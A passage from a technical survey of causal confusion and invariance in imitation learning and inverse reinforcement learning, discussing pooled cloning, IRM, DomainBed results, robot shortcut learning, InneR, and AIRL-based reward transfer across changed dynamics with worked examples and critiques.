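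Labeled environments can also serve as an instrument. Suppose the windy road is joined by a second road whose ruts push the car one unit further to the side on average. The average drift rises from 0 to 1 and the average steering goes from 0 to −2, so dividing the change in steering by the change in drift gives the driver's rule of −2. A test of conditional invariance on the same data would reject the drift $s$ as an invariant predictor, because the best prediction of the steering is $-1.5s$ on the first road and $-0.5-1.5s$ on the second. The division assumes that the wind is equally strong on average on both roads. If the wind had caused the extra unit of drift instead, it would give −1.

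The diagram-based methods of Zhang and colleagues, Kumor and colleagues, and Tagor and colleagues take the diagram as given and assume the demonstrations come from one environment. Tagor and colleagues describe learning the diagram from data, either beforehand or together with the policy, as an important open problem. Demonstrations from several environments would be useful for that.

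## Diverse demonstrations without an invariance penalty

Demonstrations from several environments can help a policy even if no algorithm compares the environments. Pooled cloning has mostly served as the weak baseline so far, but it can sometimes remove a spurious feature by itself, as a small example modeled on Bica and colleagues' control tasks shows.

An expert observes one number $s$, such as the angle of a pole, and takes the action $a=s$. The learner observes $s$ and a scaled copy $c=k\cdot s$, where the multiplier $k$ depends on the environment. It fits a linear policy $\hat a=w_s s+w_c c$, which equals $(w_s+k\,w_c)\,s$.

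With demonstrations from a single environment where $k=1$, any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. Training that starts with both weights at zero ends at 0.5 and 0.5, because the two inputs are identical in these demonstrations. In a new environment with $k=-1$, this policy outputs zero at every angle, and the pole falls.

A second environment with $k=2$ adds the requirement $w_s+2w_c=1$. Subtracting the first requirement, $w_s+w_c=1$, gives $w_c=0$, so $w_s=1$. The policy is now correct for every multiplier, without a penalty or environment labels.

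A neural network can fit more functions. The policy $\hat a=s+\beta(c-s)(c-2s)$ also fits both environments perfectly for any $\beta$, but at $k=-1$ it is wrong by $6\beta s^2$. A third multiplier would rule out this function, but a similar cubic function would still fit. How well pooled cloning works with few environments therefore depends on how strongly training favors simple functions.

### Noisy actions and better predictors

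Now suppose the expert's actions are noisy, $a=s+u$, where $u$ is independent of $s$ and both have variance 1. With 50 independent moments from each of the two environments, least squares estimates $w_c$ with a standard error of 0.2. At $k=-1$, the policy's response to $s$ should be 1 but is typically off by about 0.5. If the multipliers are 1 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 2, the standard error rises to 2, and it takes a hundred times as many recordings to bring it back to 0.2.

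More recordings do not help when the copy predicts the action better than the observed cause does. Suppose the expert again plays exactly $a=s$, but the learner's own sensor adds noise of variance 1 to $s$, while the copy is exact. With unlimited data, pooled cloning then gives these linear policies:

| Multipliers in training | Weight on the noisy state | Weight on the copy | Response to $s$ at $k=-1$ |
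|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.09 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best response from the noisy sensor alone is 0.5. In the first three rows the policy pushes in the wrong direction, and additional positive multipliers make this less severe but don't correct it. In the last row the copy's correlation with the action cancels out in the mixture, so pooled cloning gives the copy no weight.

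An invariance method requires less of the data than pooled cloning does. With multipliers 1 and 2, the copy's relation to the action already differs between the environments, while the noisy state's relation to the action stays the same, so a test of conditional invariance would reject the copy. Pooled cloning needs recordings in which the copy is no longer useful on average.

### A benchmark for pooled training

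The best-known comparison of pooled training with its alternatives comes from image classification. Researchers there call an environment a *domain*, and call learning from several domains to predict in a new one *domain generalization*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules.

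They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, training on all but one of a dataset's environments and testing on the one left out. For each combination they tried 20 random settings of the training options, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 networks. The first is to pick the network that is most accurate on held-out examples from the training environments. The second is to leave out each training environment in turn and pick the settings that do best on the one left out. The third, which they call an oracle, uses the test environment, so it is not a valid benchmark.

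| Average accuracy (%) | Held-out training examples | Leave one environment out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, all datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM, all datasets | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Environment classifier (DANN), all datasets | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Best of the nine algorithms, all datasets | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| Pooled training, Colored MNIST only | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
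| IRM, Colored MNIST only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

Under every rule, no algorithm beat pooled training by more than a point on average. DANN, which uses the same idea as ICIL's invariance loss, did slightly worse. Pooled training also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning, and acknowledge that some of the other algorithms might improve with the same techniques.

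IRM had a clear lead only on Colored MNIST, and only with the oracle. Leaving one environment out for selection could not reveal this lead, because Colored MNIST has three environments and one is reserved for testing, so IRM trains on a single environment and has no other environment to compare it with. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), held-out training examples mislead the selection because they contain the spurious correlation too. Held-out driving recordings do not reveal the failure of the dashboard-light policy for the same reason.

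Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all of the benchmark's datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. Pooled training is well suited to that kind of change. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that an invariance penalty adds little when a robot meets new lighting or furniture, but weak evidence about cases like the brake light, where the relation between an input and the expert's action can change.

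More recent work supports this distinction. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on text classification with shortcuts they had planted in the training data. For one shortcut, they inserted a word associated with a class before neutral words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment. They created other shortcuts through a hidden common cause and biased selection of examples.

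IRM beat pooled training in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training data, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points because it did not use clues that still worked there. The test favors IRM because each shortcut reverses completely, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed language model. In their review of earlier language studies, they find that IRM helps little when the environments are natural categories such as genres, and more when researchers build the environments to differ in a known bias.

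### Thirty-two rooms

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examines how well cloned policies generalize when they rely only on varied demonstrations. The researchers collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which was easy to carry from room to room, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations, cloned a policy from each set, and tested it in eight rooms that were not in its training data.

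The distance from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training environments or objects. Extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. When every room had its own object, performance leveled off at about 50 demonstrations per room, or 400 in total for 8 rooms, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

Policies trained on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 rooms were tested in new rooms with new objects, where they succeeded in 85% of trials at pouring water and 92.5% at placing the mouse. The team then used the same recipe for two more tasks, with four people collecting the data in one afternoon, and reached success rates of 87.5% for folding towels and 90% for unplugging a charger. The power law predicts that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 rooms, 37 times as many. This is a long extrapolation from six data points, and the team has not checked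 it.

Rooms differ in far more than 32 ways, so the data would not have met Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition for IRM, which requires more environments than spurious directions. Pooled cloning probably succeeded because most of those differences, such as the wallpaper, are unrelated to the bottle's position, so the data contain few shortcuts.

The results also depended on an image encoder that was pretrained on a large collection of other images and then fine-tuned during policy training. Without the pretraining, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The study did not compare its policies with an invariance method. The team found that a policy's error on held-out recordings often did not match its real performance, so they judged policies by running them. Roboticists can do this in a new room with moderate effort. It is a legitimate way to select networks, though DomainBed's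 rules do not allow it.

In *The Moving Eye*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one robot arm to put a pen in a holder and a second arm to hold the camera. A policy trained with the camera in a single position succeeded in 85% of trials from that position but in only 43% when the camera moved. When the camera moved in a quarter of the training episodes and was fixed at varying positions in the rest, the success rates were 86% and 83%, respectively. Tang and colleagues report that adding more fixed positions alone was not enough. They also had to vary the holder's position, because otherwise the policy learned its usual position instead of locating it visually.

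### When pooling creates a shortcut

Pooling can also create a spurious correlation that none of the separate datasets contains. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many independent sources. Viewpoints and tasks vary little within each source, and the sources hardly overlap. When Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead picked up a coke can, a task that occurs only in a different source from the spoon task.

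They measure the shortcut by how much a task-irrelevant factor $v$, such as the viewpoint, reveals about a task-relevant factor $u$, such as the object's position. They scale this quantity so that 0 means nothing and 1 means everything. If two equally large sources share no values of either factor, and $u$ and $v$ are independent within each source, it equals

$$\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2),$$

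where the entropy $H$ measures variety in bits. If each source has one viewpoint and one object position, $C$ is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the position completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four positions in each source, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the value falls to one third.

The kind of variety matters, as it did for the copy with different multipliers. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in a simulated dataset from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, one of the models they tested, dropped to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

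Xing and colleagues also trained a real robot arm, starting from π0, a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. One set of demonstrations showed one object from viewpoint A, and the other a second object from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot often followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction and succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%. Using software to generate each scene as it would look from the other viewpoint raised the rate from 20% to 55%.

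An invariance method would not have fixed the problem with the original two sets. They share no viewpoint and no instruction, so a test of conditional invariance has no common cases to compare. An environment classifier like ICIL's would push the encoder to discard the instruction as well as the viewpoint, since either one identifies the set. The third object helps because it gives the two sets something in common.

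Collecting such data is expensive, so algorithmic remedies remain attractive. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) introduces "task scrubbing", an adversarial training method in the same family as DANN. It makes robot policies rely less on visual shortcuts and more on the instruction, and it often eliminated the shortcuts in simulated and real tests. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It alters recorded trajectories to look as if they came from other environments, learns features that stay the same across the versions, and trains the policy to predict the future values of those features. On LIBERO-Plus, a test of robustness to visual changes, the policy succeeded in 69.1% of trials, 11.4 points more than the strongest alternative.

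### What the expert may know

Engineers can also change how the expert behaves. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the person giving the demonstrations while still recording everything for the learner. In their robot experiment, a person steers an arm to push a peg into a hole of matching shape. An expert who can see the hole turns the peg to fit and inserts it, while an expert whose video feed masks the hole has to feel around until the peg drops in.

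The table shows results for policies trained on square and star-shaped pegs and tested on two new shapes. In some runs, Zisselman and colleagues added random noise to the expert's images instead of masking the hole.

| What the expert saw | Successful demonstrations | Clone on plus shape | Clone on ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 58% | 62% |
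| Very strong noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The clone of the masked expert also did better on the two training shapes, with 96% on both against 71% and 67%.

The hole's shape is a cause of the sighted expert's action, so an invariance method would rightly keep it, but two shapes are too few to learn what to do with a third. Chen, Liang and Lin's guarantee for cloning from causes does not hold here either, because it requires that the causes take no new values, and a third shape is a new value. The masked expert responds to contact forces and to what has already been tried, which are similar for every shape. The shape then becomes a spurious feature because the recordings show it but the expert never saw it, which is the reverse of the hidden-confounder problem.

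Zisselman and colleagues' theory puts a limit on how much worse the clone does than the best policy for each task. Apart from terms for training error and for the number of demonstrations per task, the limit grows with

$$\mathcal{E}_{gen}+\sqrt{I/m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks, $I$ is how much information about the particular task the expert's decisions use, and $\mathcal{E}_{gen}$ is how often the expert departs from the best action. Cutting $I$ to a quarter has the same effect on the second term as demonstrating four times as many tasks. A blindfold lowers $I$ but may raise $\mathcal{E}_{gen}$, and the row for very strong noise shows the effect of hiding too much from the expert. The proof covers only a finite set of actions, so it does not strictly apply to the robot arm.

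Zisselman and colleagues found that, in two video games, players who saw only their immediate surroundings took longer than players who saw the full view (51.6 steps on average in a maze, against 28.6). But policies trained to imitate the players with the limited view did better on new levels. The longer recordings do not explain the difference, because the policy trained on full-view play still overfitted even after they gave it about twice as many demonstrations to match the number of steps.

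This approach needs a separate blindfold for each task and a learner with memory, so that it can copy a search that depends on earlier attempts. The expert must also be able to explore safely, which is impossible for a driver who cannot see the car ahead.

### Penalizing inconsistent responses

Another alternative changes the training objective but still needs only one environment. A standard way to make a policy robust is to penalize its sensitivity, meaning how much the action changes when an observed variable changes a little. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, argue that this weakens the policy's response to every variable, including the ones that matter. Their method, InneR, instead penalizes responses that differ between similar moments. If moving a banana does not change the robot's action at one moment, moving it should not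 change the action at the next.

Let $J(s)$ be the matrix of sensitivities, with a row for each of the $m$ action dimensions and a column for each of the $n$ observed variables. InneR groups moments at which the policy is sensitive to similar things, averages $J^\top J$ within each group, and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$ of the average. These measure the policy's sensitivity along different directions. The penalty is the share outside the $m$ strongest directions,

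$$\frac{\lambda_{m+1}+\dots+\lambda_n}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n}.$$

To test for spurious correlations, Christie and colleagues simulated a point that has to move to one of two goals. The sign of one variable indicates the correct goal. The irrelevant variables had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct goal in training and none in the test. The table also includes their simulation of a drone that has to land on a target, which has a similar spurious correlation.

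| Policy | Point: final distance, cloning | Point: final distance, InneR | Drone: landings, cloning | Drone: landings, InneR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 7.0 | 3.2 | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| Diffusion policy | 5.2 | 2.7 | 59.4% | 76.6% |

Two standard sensitivity penalties did worse than plain cloning in all four cases. A version of InneR that treats all moments as one group did worse than cloning in three of them, because the variables that matter can change during a task.

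The scaled copy suggests one reason the standard penalties fail. When $k=1$, a weight of 1 on the cause and 0 on the copy gives a sum of squares of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each gives 0.5. A penalty on the size of the sensitivities is therefore lower for the policy that splits its weight between the cause and the copy.

InneR would not fix that example either. A policy that uses $s$ at one moment and the copy at another would incur a penalty of one half if both moments fell in the same group. A linear policy that gives $s$ and the copy weights of 0.5 each responds the same way at every moment, so its penalty is zero. InneR can therefore remove erratic reliance on a spurious feature but not consistent reliance, which a second environment could reveal.

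InneR raised the average success rate from 18% to 57% across three tasks on a real robot arm, with three irrelevant pieces of fruit on the table. Without the fruit, InneR and cloning were about equal, at 75% and 73%. Training took five to six and a half times as long in the simulated tests. Christie and colleagues have not tried InneR on policies that take images directly, so on the real arm a separate vision system had to turn the camera picture into a list of object positions.

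## Invariance applied to a learned reward

The invariance methods described so far either build a policy directly from demonstrations or use a reward that someone supplied. Another option is to infer a reward from the demonstrations and train a policy on it, but an inferred reward can also depend on spurious features. Suppose an algorithm infers a reward for having the dashboard light on when the gap is short. In the car used for the demonstrations, this mistake is harmless because the agent can turn on the light only by braking. In a car whose light is broken, the agent gets no reward for braking.

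Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found such failures in rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories. In one task, a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The learned reward ranked pairs of new trajectories correctly 97.6% of the time, but a policy trained on it succeeded in only 60.3% of trials, against 99.0% for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward still scored the worse policy more than twice as high (277 against 124). Most trajectories in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

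Deleting irrelevant inputs did not help on this task, because the true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of causal confusion "reward confusion".

### Getting a reward from a classifier

GAIL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the learner's and uses it to measure how closely the learner's trajectories resemble the expert's. The policy learns to produce steps that the classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. When the policy succeeds, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every step, so it is useless as a reward.

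Fu and colleagues changed the classifier so that a reward remains at the end. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the estimated probability that a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ comes from the expert is

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the learner's probability of the action, which the algorithm knows, and $f$ is the function the classifier has to learn. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy, which receives the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)=f-\log\pi$. At the end of training, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this means $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy.

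On its own, this $f$ is a poor reward for a new environment, because it rewards the agent for doing what the expert would have done in the old one. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a junction and two roads that both lead back to it. Turning left leads to a clear road, worth +1, and turning right leads to a traffic jam, worth −1. A reward of +1 for the left turn itself and −1 for the right turn produces the same behavior. But if roadworks swap where the two turns lead, an agent rewarded for the turns keeps turning left and drives into the jam on every round.

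In general, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards. AIRL deals with this by splitting $f$ into two parts,

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The term $h$ absorbs the ambiguous part, and $g$ is the reward that the engineer takes to the new environment.

### When the reward carries over

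Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and so gives the right policy under any transition dynamics, if all of these conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward $g$ also depends only on the state.
- The training dynamics are deterministic.
- All states in the training environment are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
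- Training has found the optimal $f$.

The first condition rules out a driver who dislikes hard braking for its own sake, because that driver's reward depends on the action. The junction example shows why the states must be linked. The junction leads to both roads, but no state leads to both the junction and a road. Without discounting, a reward of 5 at the junction, −4 on the clear road and −6 in the jam produces the same choices as the true reward, since a round trip is still worth +1 or −1. If the council then builds a lay-by where cars can wait at the junction, an agent with this reward will wait there forever and collect 5 at every step. If the lay-by had existed during the demonstrations, the driver's choice not to wait there would have ruled this reward out.

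In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged simulated "ant" to run and then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A policy retrained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl forward on the hind legs and scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, carried over without retraining, scored −58.8 and did not move forward. In a maze whose walls moved, rewards that depended on the action led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

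Demonstrations from several sources can replace some of these conditions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned from at least two experts carries over to any dynamics if the experts acted under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics.

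### Experts with different tastes

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, also learn from several experts, but theirs differ mainly in their preferences. They treat each expert's preferences as an intervention on the process that produces the trajectories, so a group of experts with the same preferences serves as an environment, as a car or a hospital did in earlier sections. They want a reward based on features for which the probability that a step is expert-level is the same in every group. They know of no earlier work that used invariance to recover a reward by inverse reinforcement learning.

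Their starting point is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that experts choose better trajectories more often, but not always. The probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$p(\xi)=\frac{e^{\psi^\top\varphi(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $\varphi(\xi)$ are learned features of the trajectory, $\psi$ are their weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For each group of experts, the method adds the IRM penalty, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a fixed multiplier.

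Here the gradient is easy to calculate. The average log-probability of group $e$'s trajectories is $\psi^\top$ times the group's average features, minus $\log Z$. The derivative of the first term is the group's average features, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the average features under the model. The penalty for group $e$ is therefore

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}[\varphi(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi(\xi)]\,\big\|^2,$$

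the squared gap between what this group's experts do on average and what the model would do.

### Three paths across a grid

In the first experiment, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts each follow a different path. The number of demonstrations per group is very uneven, at 40, 10 and 1 according to the paper's text or 400, 25 and 3 according to a figure caption.

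A simplified calculation shows how the unevenness affects the reward. Suppose the three paths are the only possible trajectories, and the reward is a single number for each. Pooled training makes each path as probable as its share of the demonstrations. With 40, 10 and 1, this gives:

| Path | Demonstrations | Probability | Reward above the third path | Penalty for this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
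| First | 40 | 78% | 3.69 | 0.12 |
| Second | 10 | 20% | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| Third | 1 | 2% | 0 | 11.19 |

The average reward under the model is 3.34 above the third path's reward. The last column is the squared difference between this average and the reward of the group's own path. All three paths reach the goal, but the pooled reward strongly favors the popular one. The penalty is zero for every group only if the three paths earn the same reward.

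In this example, however, the penalty isn't needed. Ovinnikov and colleagues' objective averages the fit within each group before adding up the groups, so a group with one demonstration counts as much as a group with forty. This averaging alone would make the three rewards equal.

On the actual grid, the learned rewards overfitted to the demonstrated paths when there was no penalty or only an ordinary penalty on the size of the features. With the invariance penalty, the learned reward took the different paths into account, and a stronger penalty improved it further. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that this reward would be easier to reuse if someone added obstacles, but they did not test this and compared only pictures of the rewards.

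A second grid gives better evidence that the invariance penalty does more than rebalance the groups. It has five groups of 50 trajectories each, all moving horizontally toward a goal. Pooled training again overfitted to the paths. A smoothness penalty, which limits how quickly the reward can change, gave a simpler reward but did not capture the rise toward the goal. The invariance penalty recovered this rise.

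The mathematics of the gridworld algorithm also has a problem. In an appendix, Ovinnikov and colleagues derive how the penalty changes the features, and the resulting gradient is the features multiplied by a single number, which depends on how far the experts' visits to states differ from the model's. This update shrinks all the features in the same proportion, but the closed form implies that each feature should change according to its own gap. If the experiments used the appendix's formula, the invariance penalty may have worked largely as a stronger version of the ordinary penalty on size.

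### Retraining simulated robots

Larger problems have too many trajectories to compute $Z$, so Ovinnikov and colleagues add the penalty to the classifier in adversarial methods such as AIRL. For each group in turn, their algorithm, CI-AIRL, trains the classifier to separate that group's steps from the policy's, then updates the policy. The penalty applies to the classifier's loss gradient with respect to a multiplier on its output. The link to the closed form is exact only when the policy has fully adapted to the current reward.

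They tested this on five walking and running robots in the simulator MuJoCo, using 10 expert trajectories for each. After learning a reward, they used it to train a new policy from scratch in a simulator with altered body mass, joint range, actuator (motor) range or ground friction. The scores below are true rewards after a million training steps with altered body mass, averaged over five training runs, with the spread after the ±. MEIRL is a maximum entropy method adapted to large problems.

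| Reward learned with | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, no penalty | 581 ± 1,049 | −3 ± 1 | 78 ± 88 | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,452 ± 1,759 |
| AIRL, smoothness | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 3,383 ± 234 | 4,389 ± 727 | 1,789 ± 1,643 |
| AIRL, invariance | 1,880 ± 935 | 4,163 ± 517 | 3,335 ± 222 | 4,478 ± 533 | 5,108 ± 119 |
| GAIL, no penalty | −746 ± 468 | 328 ± 66 | 1,638 ± 1,420 | 886 ± 405 | 123 ± 72 |
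| GAIL, smoothness | 221 ± 525 | 553 ± 277 | 1,832 ± 832 | 1,404 ± 1,283 | 77 ± 5 |
| GAIL, invariance | 230 ± 566 | 1,173 ± 540 | 2,637 ± 1,115 | 2,366 ± 1,680 | 550 ± 1,692 |
| MEIRL, no penalty | −67 ± 112 | 169 ± 345 | 3 ± 0 | −177 ± 211 | 56 ± 3 |
| MEIRL, smoothness | −365 ± 144 | 917 ± 132 | 1,045 ± 55 | −335 ± 85 | 1,001 ± 1,890 |
| MEIRL, invariance | 153 ± 1,134 | 2,520 ± 994 | 2,351 ± 679 | 1,372 ± 1,469 | 3,100 ± 2,411 |
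| Expert | 3,168 ± 1,716 | 3,565 ± 527 | 3,120 ± 524 | 4,341 ± 2,020 | 4,774 ± 2,064 |

The invariance penalty gave the highest average in 14 of the 15 comparisons with altered mass, and in 55 of 60 across all four changes to the physics. With AIRL, the smoothness penalty alone gave most of the improvement on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Invariance added the clearest gain on Humanoid, where smoothness made the results worse. Several of the other differences are small compared with the spread.

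Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty strengths in a way that favors their method. They tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for the invariance penalty but only 1 and 10 for smoothness, besides zero for each. Their graphs show the three best-performing strengths on each task, and their tables use strengths selected separately for each task. They describe no separate data for this choice, so it probably relied on the same true rewards they report as results. Even if all the strengths were equally good, the best of four noisy averages would lie about one standard error above the typical one, and the best of two about half a standard error above. An engineer with only demonstrations could not choose strengths this way, because the true reward is unknown. Ovinnikov and colleagues consider the need to tune the penalty for each task the main limitation of their method.

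Another weakness is that the paper's argument concerns experts with different preferences, but in these tests a single pretrained policy per robot supplied the demonstrations. The researchers made them diverse by adding random noise to the action in 30% of the steps, so groups of these trajectories would have few systematic differences. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when training environments are very similar, the IRM penalty can stay small even if the features are spurious. The penalty may therefore have helped mainly by regularizing the classifier in general.

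Fu and colleagues offer another reason why rewards learned without a penalty do so badly here. By the end of adversarial training, the classifier has adapted to the latest policy and can "forget" what it learned from earlier ones, so it poorly guides a new policy trained from scratch. To reduce this forgetting, they also trained the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds. The −3 on Walker2d may reflect this problem rather than a spurious correlation. Ovinnikov and colleagues report that the penalty made no significant difference during the original training and helped only when they reused the rewards, which fits either explanation. Retraining a policy in the unaltered simulator would help distinguish the two explanations.

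None of the experiments includes a cloned policy. GAIL was designed to produce a policy, but the experiments use it only as a source of rewards. The tables therefore show which learned rewards work best when the physics changes, but not whether any of them works better than a cloned policy, with or without an invariance penalty.

### What the experts must share

Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all the experts optimize the same reward, at least in part, and their method looks for the common part. This helps more than an invariance penalty on a policy when drivers have different temperaments. Suppose a cautious driver keeps 30 to 40 metres behind the car ahead and a hasty one keeps 15 to 25. They brake at different distances, so a penalty on the policy pushes it to ignore the gap. But a reward that is zero when the gap is above ten metres and strongly negative below that gives both drivers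 the same average reward, so an invariance penalty on the reward is close to zero. The agent can still learn from this reward not to crash.

The common part can also leave out things that matter. If only one of the two drivers slows down outside schools, the penalty pushes the reward towards giving schools no weight, even if that driver is right. If both drivers tailgate lorries to save fuel, the habit stays in the reward. The method cannot distinguish differences in taste from mistakes, or shared habits from shared goals. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, also lists differences in people's preferences as a persistent problem in reward models for language models, along with confounding by user-specific factors.

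Ovinnikov and colleagues say that their approach also applies when the groups face different dynamics or start from different states. This is doubtful because the closed form compares every group with the same model average. The penalty can be zero for every group only if their average features are the same, which is a weak form of marginal invariance. But a driver keeps longer gaps on a wet road than on a dry one, even though the reward is the same. The penalty would then discourage the use of the gap, much as ICIL's classifier discouraged the use of severity in the two hospitals. Calculating the model's average separately under each group's dynamics would remove the conflict, but it would require a model or simulator of every road in the recordings.

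## Invariant policies and learned rewards when the dynamics change

Ovinnikov and colleagues trained a new policy on the learned reward each time they altered the physics. An invariant policy is reused without retraining, so it can succeed only if the actions that were best under the old dynamics are still good under the new ones.

This difference is the basis for Ng and Russell's 2000 claim that rewards are more portable than policies. The Gradient explains that a reward quantifies how good or bad an action is, so anyone who has the right reward can learn a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, without knowing how the human chose each action.

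Villin and colleagues make the claim measurable. Let $r^E$ be the expert's reward, $\pi_P(r)$ the best policy for a reward $r$ under the dynamics $P$, and $V_P^{\pi}(r^E)$ the value of a policy $\pi$ under $P$, scored with the expert's reward. They judge a learned reward $r$ by its worst loss over a set of possible dynamics:

$$\max_{P}\Big[V_P^{\pi_P(r^E)}(r^E)-V_P^{\pi_P(r)}(r^E)\Big].$$

The learned reward gets a new policy $\pi_P(r)$ for each $P$. To score a cloned policy in the same way, we would have to put the same $\pi$ in the second term every time. It can only do well throughout if one policy is good under all the dynamics, and the equation for the best action gives no reason to expect that:

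$$Q_P(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_P(s',a').$$

Here $Q_P(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The dynamics affect this value through the next state and everything after it.

### A bridge and a road

Suppose an agent at a fork wants to reach a town. The bridge takes two steps, one to get onto it and one to cross. The road takes five. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the expert takes the bridge.

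In other environments, wind makes each attempt to get onto the bridge succeed only with probability $p$. A failed attempt uses a step and leaves the agent at the fork. Getting onto the bridge takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the whole route takes $1/p+1$ steps on average, which is fewer than 5 when $p > 1/4$.

| $p$ | Cost of the bridge | Cost of the road | Best route | Loss from always taking the bridge |
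|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Bridge | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | Bridge | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5 | Bridge | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 5 | Road | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5 | Road | 6 |

Suppose we have demonstrations from the first three environments. The expert takes the bridge in all of them, so the action given the position is the same across environments, and a test of conditional invariance accepts position as a feature. The resulting policy also takes the bridge at $p=0.1$, where it needs 11 steps on average. A planner with the true reward and the correct $p$ takes the road and needs 5 steps.

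The expert's action does depend on the position, so the policy has not confused a correlate with a cause. The action also depends on $p$, but the demonstrations don't show this because the expert's choice is the same for every $p$ above 1/4. Bica and colleagues exclude this case from ICIL by assuming that the state has the same dynamics in every environment.

If the expert doesn't notice the wind either, he also keeps trying the bridge at $p=0.1$. The invariant policy then does what an imitator should, and the planner does better than the expert. So the two approaches may also have different aims, the first to match the expert and the second to reach the expert's goal.

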